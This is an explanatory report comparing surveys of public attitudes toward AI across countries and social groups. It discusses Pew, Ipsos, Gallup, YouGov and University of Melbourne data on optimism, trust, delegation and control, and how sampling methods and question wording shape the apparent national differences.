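# How Preferred Relationships with Advanced AI Differ by Country and Social Group

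## What the surveys compare and how they measure it

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) differs considerably between countries and between social groups within them. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a survey that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, conducted in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Half of American adults said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. No two countries in the survey were further apart on this answer.

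Only 22% of South Koreans were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% of Americans, and 61% of South Koreans were equally excited and concerned. These figures are little evidence that South Koreans are keen on AI, use it more than Americans do, or would let it run more of their lives. The question did not cover how much an AI should decide on its own.

### Optimism, use, delegation and control

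Optimism about AI means expecting it to do more good than harm, or feeling excited about it. Pew's question measures this, as does a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity in the latest round of the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs.

Willingness to use AI is more personal than optimism about it, and the two can differ. Someone may use a chatbot every morning because her employer expects it and still think the world would be better off without it. Countries can show the same pattern. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that in a Gallup survey, wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future.

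Delegation goes further than use, because a person hands an AI a decision that she or an institution would otherwise make. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Who lets AI take over?*, which analyses answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries. A patient may accept that a system diagnoses well and still refuse to have it as a doctor. But questionnaires don't always separate delegation from use. Two of the study's four statements, about AI teaching the respondent's child and diagnosing the respondent, begin "I would let". The other two begin "I would use", and the one about an AI companion mentions only support in day-to-day tasks. Respondents accepted the companion most readily, which may have as much to do with the wording as with companions.

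A person's control preference is how important she thinks it is that humans decide what an AI does. AI autonomy is the AI's freedom to act or decide without a human directing each step. These two bear most directly on a person's preferred relationship with AI, which is whether she wants it to be a controlled tool, a partner or an independent decision-maker. Willingness to delegate doesn't show which relationship she prefers, because she can hand over a task and keep the right to overrule the result. Trust in a regulator is also not enough. In a Pew survey, 89% of Indians said they trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, but this doesn't show how much freedom they would want the regulator to allow AI.

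Flanders and Nungsari (2026) use a similar classification in *Conditional Values*, their analysis of the World Values Survey. Following earlier work, they separate using AI, handing decisions to it and judging it good for society, and they put the "good or bad for humanity" question in the last category. As is typical of the field, they have no separate category for control.

The distinctions matter because people's optimism about AI doesn't show how much authority they would give it. One invented respondent is a hospital nurse who uses AI on every shift and expects it to find new drugs and shorten waiting lists. She also thinks the law should require a doctor's signature before any system changes a dose. Another is a shopkeeper who believes AI will destroy jobs and enrich a few companies. He has waited two years for a building permit from officials who expect a bribe, and he would readily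 let a program make the decision instead. On Pew's question, the nurse would count as excited and the shopkeeper as concerned, even though he is more willing than she is to let AI make the decision.

The shopkeeper example is plausible. Flanders and Nungsari describe a "substitution pathway", in which AI appeals to people because they distrust the humans who now do the job, and they cite evidence for it from research on content moderation. Their own data can't show how common such people are, because nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace a particular institution.

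### How a cross-national survey works

To compare countries, survey researchers have to find respondents, translate the questions, ask them and weight the answers. A difference between two countries in any of these steps can look like a difference of opinion.

In a probability sample, nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. Poushter and colleagues explain that Pew recruits its American panel by mailing letters to households chosen at random from the postal service's address file, which covers 90% to 98% of the population. Pew selects the adult in each household whose birthday comes next. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 other countries, most of them rich, and met people face to face in another ten, including India, Kenya and Brazil. People selected at random can still decline, and after refusals and dropouts at every stage, the American panel's cumulative response rate is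 3%.

An online panel is a pool of internet users who have signed up with a polling company to answer surveys. The company might e-mail 1,000 members in Indonesia and stop accepting responses from young city men once it has enough of them. This is quick and cheap, and where nearly everyone is online, the panel can resemble the public fairly well. In poorer countries, members are usually more urban, educated and connected than the rest of the population. Yankouskaya and colleagues used data that their survey's organisers collected online, which likewise cover only internet users. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, 49% of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI, and few such people would answer an online survey about it.

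Survey teams usually check translations through back-translation, in which one translator puts the questionnaire into the local language, another puts it back into the original, and the team compares the two versions. This catches wrong words, but it is much worse at catching differences in what people take the right words to mean. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI ChatGPT. Defining AI abstractly, as computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped. Gallup settled on a list of common uses, with named tools as examples that differ by country.

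So Gallup varies the wording to try to keep the meaning constant. Researchers call this goal measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in each group. It is hard to confirm from the answers alone. The World Values Survey lets people reply that they have never heard of AI, but the data for Morocco and Singapore contain no such replies. Flanders and Nungsari caution that this may reflect the questionnaire or its translation rather than everyone in those countries having heard of AI.

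An agree-disagree item asks how far respondents agree with a statement, such as "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor". A forced-choice item asks them to pick between opposites, such as whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Answers to agree-disagree items can reflect response style, a habit of answering that is unrelated to the content. For example, some people agree with most statements, and this habit is stronger in some countries than in others. Forced-choice items hide mixed feelings. When Gallup tested a choice between "more hopeful" and "more worried", participants objected, and one Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup now asks about each feeling in a separate yes-or-no question.

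Pew asks whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI, but also lets them say they are equally both. In a recent survey, 37% of Americans chose that answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares this survey with four others. All five found more negative than positive views, so the question format does not fully determine the result, at least within one country. Headline results can differ widely between multi-country surveys. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, whereas Pew in 2025 found no country where "more excited than concerned" was the most common answer. The two surveys asked different questions, in different sets of countries and in different years.

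The results also depend on whether the percentages include people who gave no answer. In India, 26% of people did not answer Pew's question, compared with 1% in the United States. India's low figure for concern is 19% of all adults, but about 26% of those who answered. The same problem affects the World Values Survey, which had 40,960 respondents in 24 countries. Of these, 19,389 called AI good for humanity, which is 57% of those who gave an opinion and 47% of the whole sample, before weighting.

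Weighting is the last step. If graduates make up 60% of a sample but 30% of the adult population, the statistician counts each graduate as half a person and everyone else as 1.75 people. Pew adjusts its American panel in this way for age, gender, education, party and several other traits, including how often people use the internet. The method assumes that people in the sample think like similar people outside it. This is a strong assumption when, for example, Kenyan farmers who answer web surveys represent farmers who have never been online.

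Combining countries into one "global" number requires a different kind of weighting. Flanders and Nungsari weight each national sample equally, so Andorra, with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, counts as much as Bangladesh, with more than 170 million. Pew reports the median, which is the figure for the middle country in the ranking. Neither number is an estimate of average opinion across the world's population.

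### Country-level and individual-level associations

Surveys like these invite a further mistake, which better sampling would not cure. Imagine two countries with 100 adults each.

| | Daily users of AI | Optimists among daily users | Optimists among everyone else | Optimists overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 36% |
| Country B | 20 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 64% |

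Within each country, users are more optimistic than non-users by 20 percentage points, but the country with more users has fewer optimists. The first pattern is an individual-level association, between a person's use and that person's optimism, and the second is a country-level association, between national averages. They point in opposite directions because something other than use, perhaps the job market or the newspapers, makes users and non-users alike less optimistic in Country A. Someone who saw only the national totals might infer that using AI makes people less optimistic about it. Statisticians call an inference from group averages to individuals the ecological fallacy. Pooling all 200 people doesn't solve the problem, because users then look slightly more pessimistic, with 48 optimists among the 100 users and 52 among the 100 non-users.

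Real surveys of AI come close to this pattern. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, which covers a newer Pew survey of 37 countries, Lippert (2026) describes concern as especially widespread in high-income countries. Poushter and colleagues found that richer countries also tend to have a larger share of adults who have heard a lot about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between that share and income per head (1 would be a perfect straight line).

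Within countries, by contrast, people who know more about AI tend to worry less about it. According to the chapter on concern in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the 25 countries, and in many countries so were people who spent less time online. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. From these individual-level results alone, one would have expected people in richer, better-informed countries to worry less.

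Anyone who explains the country differences by income or culture has to say whether they are explaining an association across countries or among individuals. Even if societies that picture the self as connected to its surroundings report warmer feelings about AI on average, the individuals who hold that picture don't necessarily feel warmer about it.

### Present AI and more capable AI

Most large surveys ask about current AI products or AI in daily life, and few ask about systems more capable than people. Pew describes AI to respondents as something designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. The overview of global polling in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) mostly covers AI at work, trust in governments to regulate AI, AI companions, and whether AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks (59% of respondents worldwide thought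 so in 2025).

Academic research has much the same gap. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and were surprised to find that hardly any of the empirical ones covered artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual tasks. They also found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. Only about a tenth of the studies compared several countries, while 28% dealt with the United States.

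Most of the available percentages are therefore indirect evidence of preferences about advanced AI. Liking a translation app doesn't show how someone would want to live with a system that outperforms them at everything. The World Values Survey question is broader, because "good or bad for humanity" sets no limit on what AI might become, but respondents have to decide for themselves what kind of AI to imagine. Judging by Gallup's trial interviews, many will think of a chatbot, though a few look further ahead. One South African businessman proudly described ChatGPT as his company's fifteenth employee, and said in the same interview that he was afraid it would kill us.

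## Online surveys that find more enthusiasm in Asia and emerging economies

Much of the evidence that Asians are keener on AI than Westerners comes from the polling company Ipsos. For its yearly AI Monitor, Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries in March and April 2026. In China, 83% said that products and services using AI made them excited, compared with 33% in the United States and 26% in Canada. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to be excited and to expect more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to be nervous.

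These results all measure optimism about AI, particularly about consumer products. Other online surveys cover trust in AI and handing tasks over to it, and their country rankings differ somewhat.

### Excited and nervous at once

Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so a respondent can report both. Across the 32 countries, half of respondents are nervous and about as many are excited, and Ipsos finds that these are often the same people. Indians are among the most excited and the most nervous, while the Japanese are in the middle on excitement and low on nervousness. Ranking countries by excitement alone would hide this difference in nervousness.

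Indians may feel both strong excitement and strong nervousness, or response style may have inflated both scores. The Monitor can't separate these explanations, but a forced-choice question can help. When Ipsos asked one in a 21-country survey for Google, 69% of Indians chose excitement, compared with 44% of Japanese people. So response style may exaggerate India's nervousness, but it doesn't account for its enthusiasm.

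The Monitor's respondents come mostly from online panels. Ipsos (2026) describes how it builds such samples in its release for the Google survey. Outside the United States, it recruits people from its own panel, from partners' panels and through "river" sampling, which finds people while they are visiting other websites. It weights the answers by gender, age, region and, where it can, education. Because these are not probability samples, Ipsos reports a "credibility interval" instead of an ordinary margin of error. For a national sample of 1,000, the interval is about 5 percentage points either way after weighting, so two countries have to differ by some 7 or 8 points for the difference to be meaningful. The difference between China and Canada is easily large enough, though the interval doesn't account for the bias of online panels.

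### Trust in emerging and advanced economies

The largest of these online studies, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about trust in AI between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the research. They recruited between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents per country from a commercial supplier's panels and matched each sample to national statistics on age, gender and region.

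Everyone read a definition of AI. The team then randomly assigned each person to one of four subjects: generative AI such as ChatGPT, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. A country's trust score combines all four, so it depends less than most survey results on what people picture when they hear "AI". Trust varied by subject, with 52% willing to trust AI in healthcare and 42% in human resources.

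Trust here means being willing to rely on a system's output and to share information with it. Trust in this sense is closer to delegation than excitement is. But respondents read about a healthcare AI system "used to inform decisions" about diagnosis and treatment, so a doctor could still make those decisions.

In emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI and 84% accepted its use at least moderately, compared with 39% and 65% in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues adopted the International Monetary Fund's grouping because they had already found that answers differed between the two groups. A division chosen after seeing the data usually looks a little cleaner than one chosen beforehand. The 18-point gap in trust across 47 countries is too large to result from that choice, but being emerging economies may not be what the enthusiastic countries have in common.

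Gillespie and colleagues single out six emerging economies as consistently enthusiastic: India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Their trust scores range from 62% to 79%. The other 11 emerging economies average about 50%, so leaving out the six shrinks the gap with advanced economies from 18 points to 11. The six Latin American countries average 49%. In Poland, which also counts as emerging, 41% trust AI, the same as in the United States. The advanced economies of Norway, Spain, Israel and Singapore all reach 50% or more.

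The division also does not follow wealth very closely. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in the emerging group, although people there are on average richer than people in Greece or Latvia, which are in the advanced group. China is in the emerging group because its income per head is still well below that of rich countries.

Emerging and advanced economies also differ much more in hope than in worry. In emerging economies, 82% of people were at least moderately optimistic and 74% were excited, compared with 61% and 51% in advanced ones. Most people in both groups were worried, 56% in emerging economies and 64% in advanced ones, so greater trust in emerging economies exists alongside widespread worry. The team's companion summary, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, reports a similar pattern for benefits and risks. Half of people in emerging economies thought the benefits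 outweighed the risks. In advanced economies, 38% thought so and 37% thought the risks were greater.

Gillespie and colleagues report that the differences between the groups hold after they control for age and education. The control for education matters because half of all respondents had been to university and the team did not match its samples on schooling. The panels may still be unrepresentative in other ways, since 80% of respondents in emerging economies said they regularly used AI, which is hard to believe of the whole adult population of Nigeria or India.

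### What a forced choice shows

The Google survey covered about 1,000 adults in each country in September and October 2025. Ipsos (2026) asked whether people were excited about the possibilities of AI, concerned about the risks, or mostly one and somewhat the other, with no neutral option. Overall, 53% leaned towards excitement, and about two thirds chose one of the two mixed answers. For 13 countries, the table shows the combined share who gave either of the two excited answers, the share who would trust AI a fair amount or a great deal to handle personal tasks, and the trust score from the Melbourne study.

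| Country | IMF group | More excited than concerned (Ipsos for Google) | Would trust AI with personal tasks (Ipsos for Google) | Willing to trust AI (Gillespie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Emerging | 80% | 89% | 79% |
| India | Emerging | 69% | 81% | 76% |
| South Korea | Advanced | 65% | 73% | 44% |
| South Africa | Emerging | 65% | 63% | 62% |
| Brazil | Emerging | 61% | 75% | 55% |
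| Argentina | Emerging | 58% | 39% | 46% |
| Singapore | Advanced | 56% | 62% | 50% |
| Poland | Emerging | 56% | 40% | 41% |
| Germany | Advanced | 47% | 35% | 32% |
| Britain | Advanced | 45% | 40% | 42% |
| Japan | Advanced | 44% | 43% | 28% |
| Canada | Advanced | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| United States | Advanced | 33% | 25% | 41% |

The two surveys used different panels and different questions but ranked countries in much the same order. Across the 21 countries that both covered, the correlation between excitement in one survey and trust in the other is about 0.8. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one company's panel or one translator's wording. Both surveys ran online, though, so they would share any error from leaving out people who are not online.

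Americans, in the bottom row, were the least excited public in the survey, but they were also sampled differently. They came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by probability sampling, a better method than the ordinary online panels used everywhere else. The difference in sampling probably isn't the main reason for their low excitement, because Canada's respondents came from an ordinary panel and were almost exactly as unexcited.

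In several countries, the public's excitement about AI doesn't match its willingness to hand over tasks. Brazilians and Argentines are about equally excited, but 75% of Brazilians would trust AI with personal tasks, compared with only 39% of Argentines. Poles are as excited as Singaporeans but much less trusting. A country's level of excitement is a good guide to its willingness to delegate for Nigeria and the United States, but a poor one for Argentina.

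Ipsos also asked people to choose between fostering advances in science through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through AI regulation, and 58% chose innovation. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) presents this as continuing public support for AI innovation. But the question is a poor measure of how much people want AI controlled, because it ties regulation to the protection of industries. A respondent who wants strict safety rules but doesn't care about protecting industries has no good answer. In the Melbourne study, which asked whether AI needs regulating, 70% said it does.

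Google also reports that 69% of people who use AI are more excited than concerned, compared with 29% of people who don't, and concludes that familiarity creates optimism. The reverse is just as plausible, since people who like the sound of AI are more likely to try it. Even if Google is right, use would explain only part of the country differences. In the year before the survey, 88% of Nigerian respondents and 54% of Americans had used an AI tool. If users were 40 points more excited than non-users in every country, that difference in use would make Nigerians about 14 points more excited than Americans, but the actual difference is 47 points. Germans and Americans use AI about equally, yet Germans are 14 points more excited.

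Countries differ even more in what people use AI for than in whether they use it. Ipsos asked people who had used AI about 14 purposes. Among Indian users, 59% had used it for companionship or support, including help with mental health, as had 55% of Nigerian users, 40% of South Koreans and 12% of Americans. For help with a major life event or decision, the figures were 57% in India, 65% in Nigeria, 54% in South Korea and 17% in the United States. Because these answers describe behaviour, they are better evidence of AI's place in people's lives than reports of excitement are, but they don't show who made the final decision when people used AI to help with one.

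### Differences within Asia

Trust in AI varies widely across Asia, though the region is often treated as uniform. In the Melbourne study, it is 76% in India, 68% in China, 50% in Singapore, 44% in South Korea and 28% in Japan. The range across all 47 countries is only slightly wider, from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland.

South Korea and Singapore are the main counterexamples to the idea that enthusiasm for AI belongs to poorer countries. Both are rich, but their respondents in the Google survey were more excited than those in any Western European country that Ipsos included. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% of respondents expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*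 (2026). That figure is weak evidence of optimism, because someone who expects to lose her job to AI would also agree.

South Koreans' answers depend heavily on the question. Most told Pew that they were equally excited and concerned. Ipsos did not offer that option, and 65% leaned towards excitement. Even so, 74% avoided the extremes by choosing one of the two mixed answers. Their answers about accuracy were also moderate. When Ipsos asked how far people trust AI to give accurate information, 12% of South Koreans replied "a great deal", the same share as in Britain and far below India's 45%. Another 67% replied "a fair amount", compared with 38% of Britons. South Korea is therefore level with Britain if only the top answer is counted, but counting both puts it at 79%, close to India and well ahead of Britain's 50%.

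Japan is harder to place because the surveys differ. The Monitor finds little nervousness there, but in the Melbourne study 70% of the Japanese were worried and only 37% excited. Part of the reason must be that the Melbourne study counted anyone who was at least "moderately" worried. People who agree in the Monitor that AI products make them nervous may feel something stronger, or may be reacting to the products rather than to AI in general. In the Google survey, 46% of both Japanese and Americans said AI is now having a positive effect on the way people work. But a quarter of Americans saw a negative effect, compared with 11% of the Japanese, and 32% of the Japanese saw no effect at all, the highest share in any of the 21 countries. These results suggest that many Japanese people feel unaffected by AI more than they feel hostile to it, and that they become more negative when a survey asks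 about risks.

In the Google survey, 56% of Japanese AI users had asked AI for advice on a personal or professional problem, compared with 27% in the United States. A smaller share of people use AI in Japan than in any other country surveyed, so Japanese users are a more select group.

### English-speaking countries and continental Europe

Western countries also differ from one another. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares nine countries that the British polling company surveyed in August 2025. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 25% to 28% thought AI would bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. Between 31% and 36% in the English-speaking countries expected more drawbacks, while 14% to 27% did in the five continental European countries.

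The contrast appeared in all 17 areas of life that YouGov asked about, and it was widest for job security. The net score for job security, which is the share who see a positive effect minus the share who see a negative one, was −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. The British were also the most negative about creative culture, at −25, and the Spanish the most positive, at +30. Experience with AI doesn't easily explain the contrast, because between 54% and 71% of people in each of the nine countries used AI in their private lives.

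The AI Monitor shows the same contrast in nervousness. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons are nervous about AI products, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries, and that 29% are excited.

A country with fewer critics of AI does not necessarily have more enthusiasts. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, Poland, France, Italy and Hungary give a neutral answer or none when asked about the merits of AI. It suggests that the real contrast is between publics that have formed a view and publics that haven't. The YouGov survey supports this only in part. In all nine countries, between 33% and 40% of people had neither a positive nor a negative view, so Britons and Americans were about as likely as the Spanish to have neither. The three countries differed in whether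 the remaining people leaned positive or negative.

In the Melbourne study, Americans and Britons were less optimistic about AI than Germans and the French, but more willing to trust AI systems, by 8 to 10 points. In the Google survey, excitement in Australia, Britain and Ireland was about the same as in Germany, Belgium and Spain, and only the United States and Canada were clearly lower. "English-speaking" may therefore be too broad a description of what is largely a North American result, at least on that question.

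The order of countries can also change for particular uses of AI. YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* reports that 55% of respondents in India were likely to engage with AI-generated social media influencers, as were 51% in the United Arab Emirates and 48% in Indonesia, which fits the usual pattern. But slightly more Australians (30%) than Singaporeans (26%) were likely to do so. Denmark, Britain and the United States tied for last at 11%, although Danes are among the more positive Europeans about AI in general.

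### Changes since 2022

The differences between countries have persisted despite a general loss of confidence. According to Ipsos, attitudes in the Monitor shifted abruptly between the 2022 and 2023 editions, after the release of ChatGPT, and have changed little since. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports averages of 52% excited and 53% nervous in 2025. The average for nervous was 50% in the 2026 edition, but this isn't firm evidence that people have become less nervous, because the Monitor expanded from 30 countries to 32, which can shift the average slightly.

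Gillespie and colleagues can make a cleaner comparison because they had already surveyed 17 of their countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Both rounds used the same methods but different respondents. Across those 17 countries, the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. Excitement fell in 11 countries, most of all in France, from 58% to 35%. Over the same two years, however, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%.

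Attitudes toward AI also worsened in enthusiastic countries. In Brazil, worry rose from 49% to 75%, and the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. In China, however, worry fell slightly. Gillespie and colleagues found no clear difference between advanced and emerging economies in how attitudes changed, though only four of the 17 countries were emerging economies. In Japan, the share willing to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%.

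South Korea was the only country where excitement grew, from 57% to 75%. South Koreans' average willingness to rely on AI was 4.1 on a seven-point scale in both years.

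## Telephone and face-to-face surveys, and why they show smaller gaps

In the online survey that Ipsos ran for Google, Brazilians were nearly twice as likely as Americans to lean towards excitement about AI. In Pew's survey from the same year, the two countries were alike, with one in ten people mainly excited and about half mainly concerned. Pew interviewed Brazilians in person, so it also reached people who would never join an online panel. It also asked a different question. Both differences affect the results, more in some countries than in others.

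### Pew's survey of 25 countries

Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. Poushter and colleagues report that the face-to-face interviews took place in Israel and all nine middle-income countries. The Australian and American respondents belonged to panels that recruit at random. The survey did not include China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so it can't be used to check the high scores from online panels there.

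In the table, "mainly excited" means more excited than concerned, and "mainly concerned" means more concerned than excited. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025).

| Country | Interviews | Mainly excited | Equally both | Mainly concerned | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Random panel | 10% | 38% | 50% | 1% | 5% |
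| Italy | Telephone | 12% | 37% | 50% | 2% | 9% |
| Australia | Random panel | 13% | 38% | 49% | 0% | 3% |
| Brazil | Face to face | 10% | 37% | 48% | 5% | 30% |
| Greece | Telephone | 10% | 39% | 47% | 3% | 17% |
| Canada | Telephone | 9% | 45% | 45% | 1% | 8% |
| Britain | Telephone | 13% | 46% | 39% | 2% | 10% |
| Argentina | Face to face | 13% | 41% | 39% | 6% | 28% |
| Spain | Telephone | 19% | 38% | 39% | 3% | 14% |
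| Poland | Telephone | 15% | 42% | 37% | 6% | 13% |
| Mexico | Face to face | 13% | 47% | 35% | 6% | 27% |
| France | Telephone | 15% | 49% | 35% | 2% | 8% |
| Netherlands | Telephone | 16% | 48% | 34% | 1% | 10% |
| Hungary | Telephone | 18% | 47% | 33% | 2% | 8% |
| Indonesia | Face to face | 14% | 49% | 32% | 5% | 43% |
| Kenya | Face to face | 17% | 43% | 31% | 10% | 49% |
| Sweden | Telephone | 22% | 45% | 31% | 2% | 8% |
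| South Africa | Face to face | 18% | 42% | 30% | 10% | 34% |
| Germany | Telephone | 17% | 53% | 29% | 1% | 4% |
| Japan | Telephone | 16% | 55% | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| Turkey | Face to face | 19% | 35% | 26% | 20% | 25% |
| Nigeria | Face to face | 20% | 36% | 24% | 20% | 32% |
| Israel | Face to face | 29% | 34% | 21% | 16% | 18% |
| India | Face to face | 16% | 39% | 19% | 26% | 35% |
| South Korea | Telephone | 22% | 61% | 16% | 1% | 21% |

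Israel had the largest share of people who were mainly excited about AI, at 29%. Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Sweden and South Korea tied for the second-largest share of mainly excited people, ahead of every middle-income country in the survey.

On Pew's question, the share of people who were mainly excited differs by at most 20 points between countries, while the share who were mainly concerned differs by as much as 34. Concern is therefore more useful than excitement for comparing countries.

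Awareness differs even more. In Japan, 53% had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 12% in Kenya and 14% in India. Fewer than half of Kenyans and Indians said they had heard even a little. South Korea is an exception among rich countries. Only 21% had heard a lot, about the same share as in Brazil.

### The World Risk Poll

A much larger survey, the World Risk Poll, puts the countries in a different order again. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, runs it every two years as part of Gallup's World Poll. Where Gallup interviews face to face, the interviewer starts at an address chosen by a supervisor, keeps to the right and tries every third household, according to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). A computer then randomly selects one household member aged 15 or over. In most rich countries, Gallup instead dials random telephone numbers or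 draws numbers from a national list.

The latest wave of the World Risk Poll, from 2025, covers 140 countries and territories but has no question about AI. Gallup last asked one in 2021, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025). Interviewers that year described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. That description is closer to AI autonomy than anything in the Pew or Ipsos surveys, but the question is about benefit and harm, not how much freedom AI should have.

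Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) reports the answers of 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Worldwide, 39% expected AI mostly to help and 28% mostly to harm. Another 30% had no opinion or didn't know.

| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% |
| Northern and Western Europe | 48% | 27% |
| Northern America | 33% | 34% |
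| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30% | 34% |
| Central and Western Africa | 30% | 37% |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% |

This poll still found sizable gaps between countries. In South Korea, 70% of people expected AI mostly to help, compared with 32% in the United States. But several of the countries that score highest in online surveys are in regions that rank near the bottom in this poll. In all four African regions, more people expected harm than help, and in Kenya 57% expected mostly harm. In Japan 62% expected mostly help, as did 67% in Finland, although both countries have very low trust in AI in the Melbourne study.

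Some of the disagreement must come from the date. Gallup did these interviews before ChatGPT, when many people presumably pictured AI as a robot. An earlier round, in 2019, covered 142 countries and gave similar results worldwide. Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI finds new Oxford study* analyses that round and describes more worry in the West than in the East. That fits the later results for the United States and East Asia but offers little evidence about Africa.

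### Indonesia and the United States

The size of a gap can depend almost entirely on which survey one reads. Indonesia and the United States are a good example.

| | Indonesia | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make them excited (Ipsos, 2026) | 76% | 33% | 43 points |
| Mainly excited (Pew, 2025) | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Mainly excited or equally both (Pew, 2025) | 63% | 48% | 15 points |
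| Mainly concerned (Pew, 2025) | 32% | 50% | 18 points |

Indonesians are the more positive public in both surveys, but the gap between the two countries is very large in Ipsos's results and very small in Pew's figures for excitement.

The third row makes the two questions more comparable by including people who feel equally excited and concerned. An Indonesian who feels this way can truthfully tell Ipsos that AI products excite her, but Pew doesn't count her as mainly excited. Including such people raises Pew's gap from 4 points to 15, or to 17 excluding people who gave no answer. About 26 points of the Ipsos gap remain unexplained.

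Israel ranks first on excitement in Pew's survey but below the 32-country average in the Ipsos Monitor, so online panels don't make every country look keener relative to the rest. The Monitor's questions are about products and services, while Pew's are about AI in daily life. Israelis may be keener on the technology than on the products, though neither survey tests this.

### The effect of a middle answer

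Offering a middle answer can greatly change a result, even within one country. When Pew and Gallup offered Americans a neutral or mixed option, only 9% gave a positive answer, according to Roser. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% chose good. The questions differ in other ways, but much of the 25-point difference probably comes from people who would have chosen a middle answer if offered one.

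The Google survey asked a similar question without a neutral option, so we can use it to estimate this effect in each country. We assume that the people who told Pew they were equally excited and concerned would have split evenly if they'd had to choose, so we add half of them to the mainly excited and leave out people who gave no answer. The table compares the result with the Google survey for the 12 countries in the previous section's table that Pew also covered.

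| Country | Pew interviews | Leaning excited, estimated from Pew | Leaning excited, Google survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Face to face | 48% | 80% | 32 points |
| Brazil | Face to face | 30% | 61% | 31 points |
| South Africa | Face to face | 43% | 65% | 22 points |
| Argentina | Face to face | 36% | 58% | 22 points |
| India | Face to face | 48% | 69% | 21 points |
| Poland | Telephone | 38% | 56% | 18 points |
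| South Korea | Telephone | 53% | 65% | 12 points |
| Britain | Telephone | 37% | 45% | 8 points |
| Germany | Telephone | 44% | 47% | 3 points |
| United States | Random panel | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Canada | Telephone | 32% | 34% | 2 points |
| Japan | Telephone | 44% | 44% | 0 points |

For Japan, Canada, Germany and the United States, the estimate almost matches the Google result. The surveys seemed to disagree about these countries mainly because Pew offered a middle answer. In the five countries where Pew interviewed people face to face, however, the Google survey found about 26 points more excitement than the estimate, compared with about 7 points in the other countries.

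The even split is only an assumption. South Korea would match the Google result if about 70% of its ambivalent respondents had leaned towards excitement, which is quite possible. But even if every ambivalent respondent had chosen excitement, the share would have been only 49% in Brazil and 70% in Nigeria, compared with 61% and 80% in the Google survey. Something besides the question must be raising the online figures in those two countries, and very probably in the other three.

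### Who is on the panel

The most obvious possible explanation is that online panels leave out people without internet access. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 44% of people with internet access expected AI mostly to help, compared with 28% of people without it. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that people with access were more optimistic at every level of education. Pew also found less concern among people who were online almost constantly. In Greece, 20% of them were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of everyone else.

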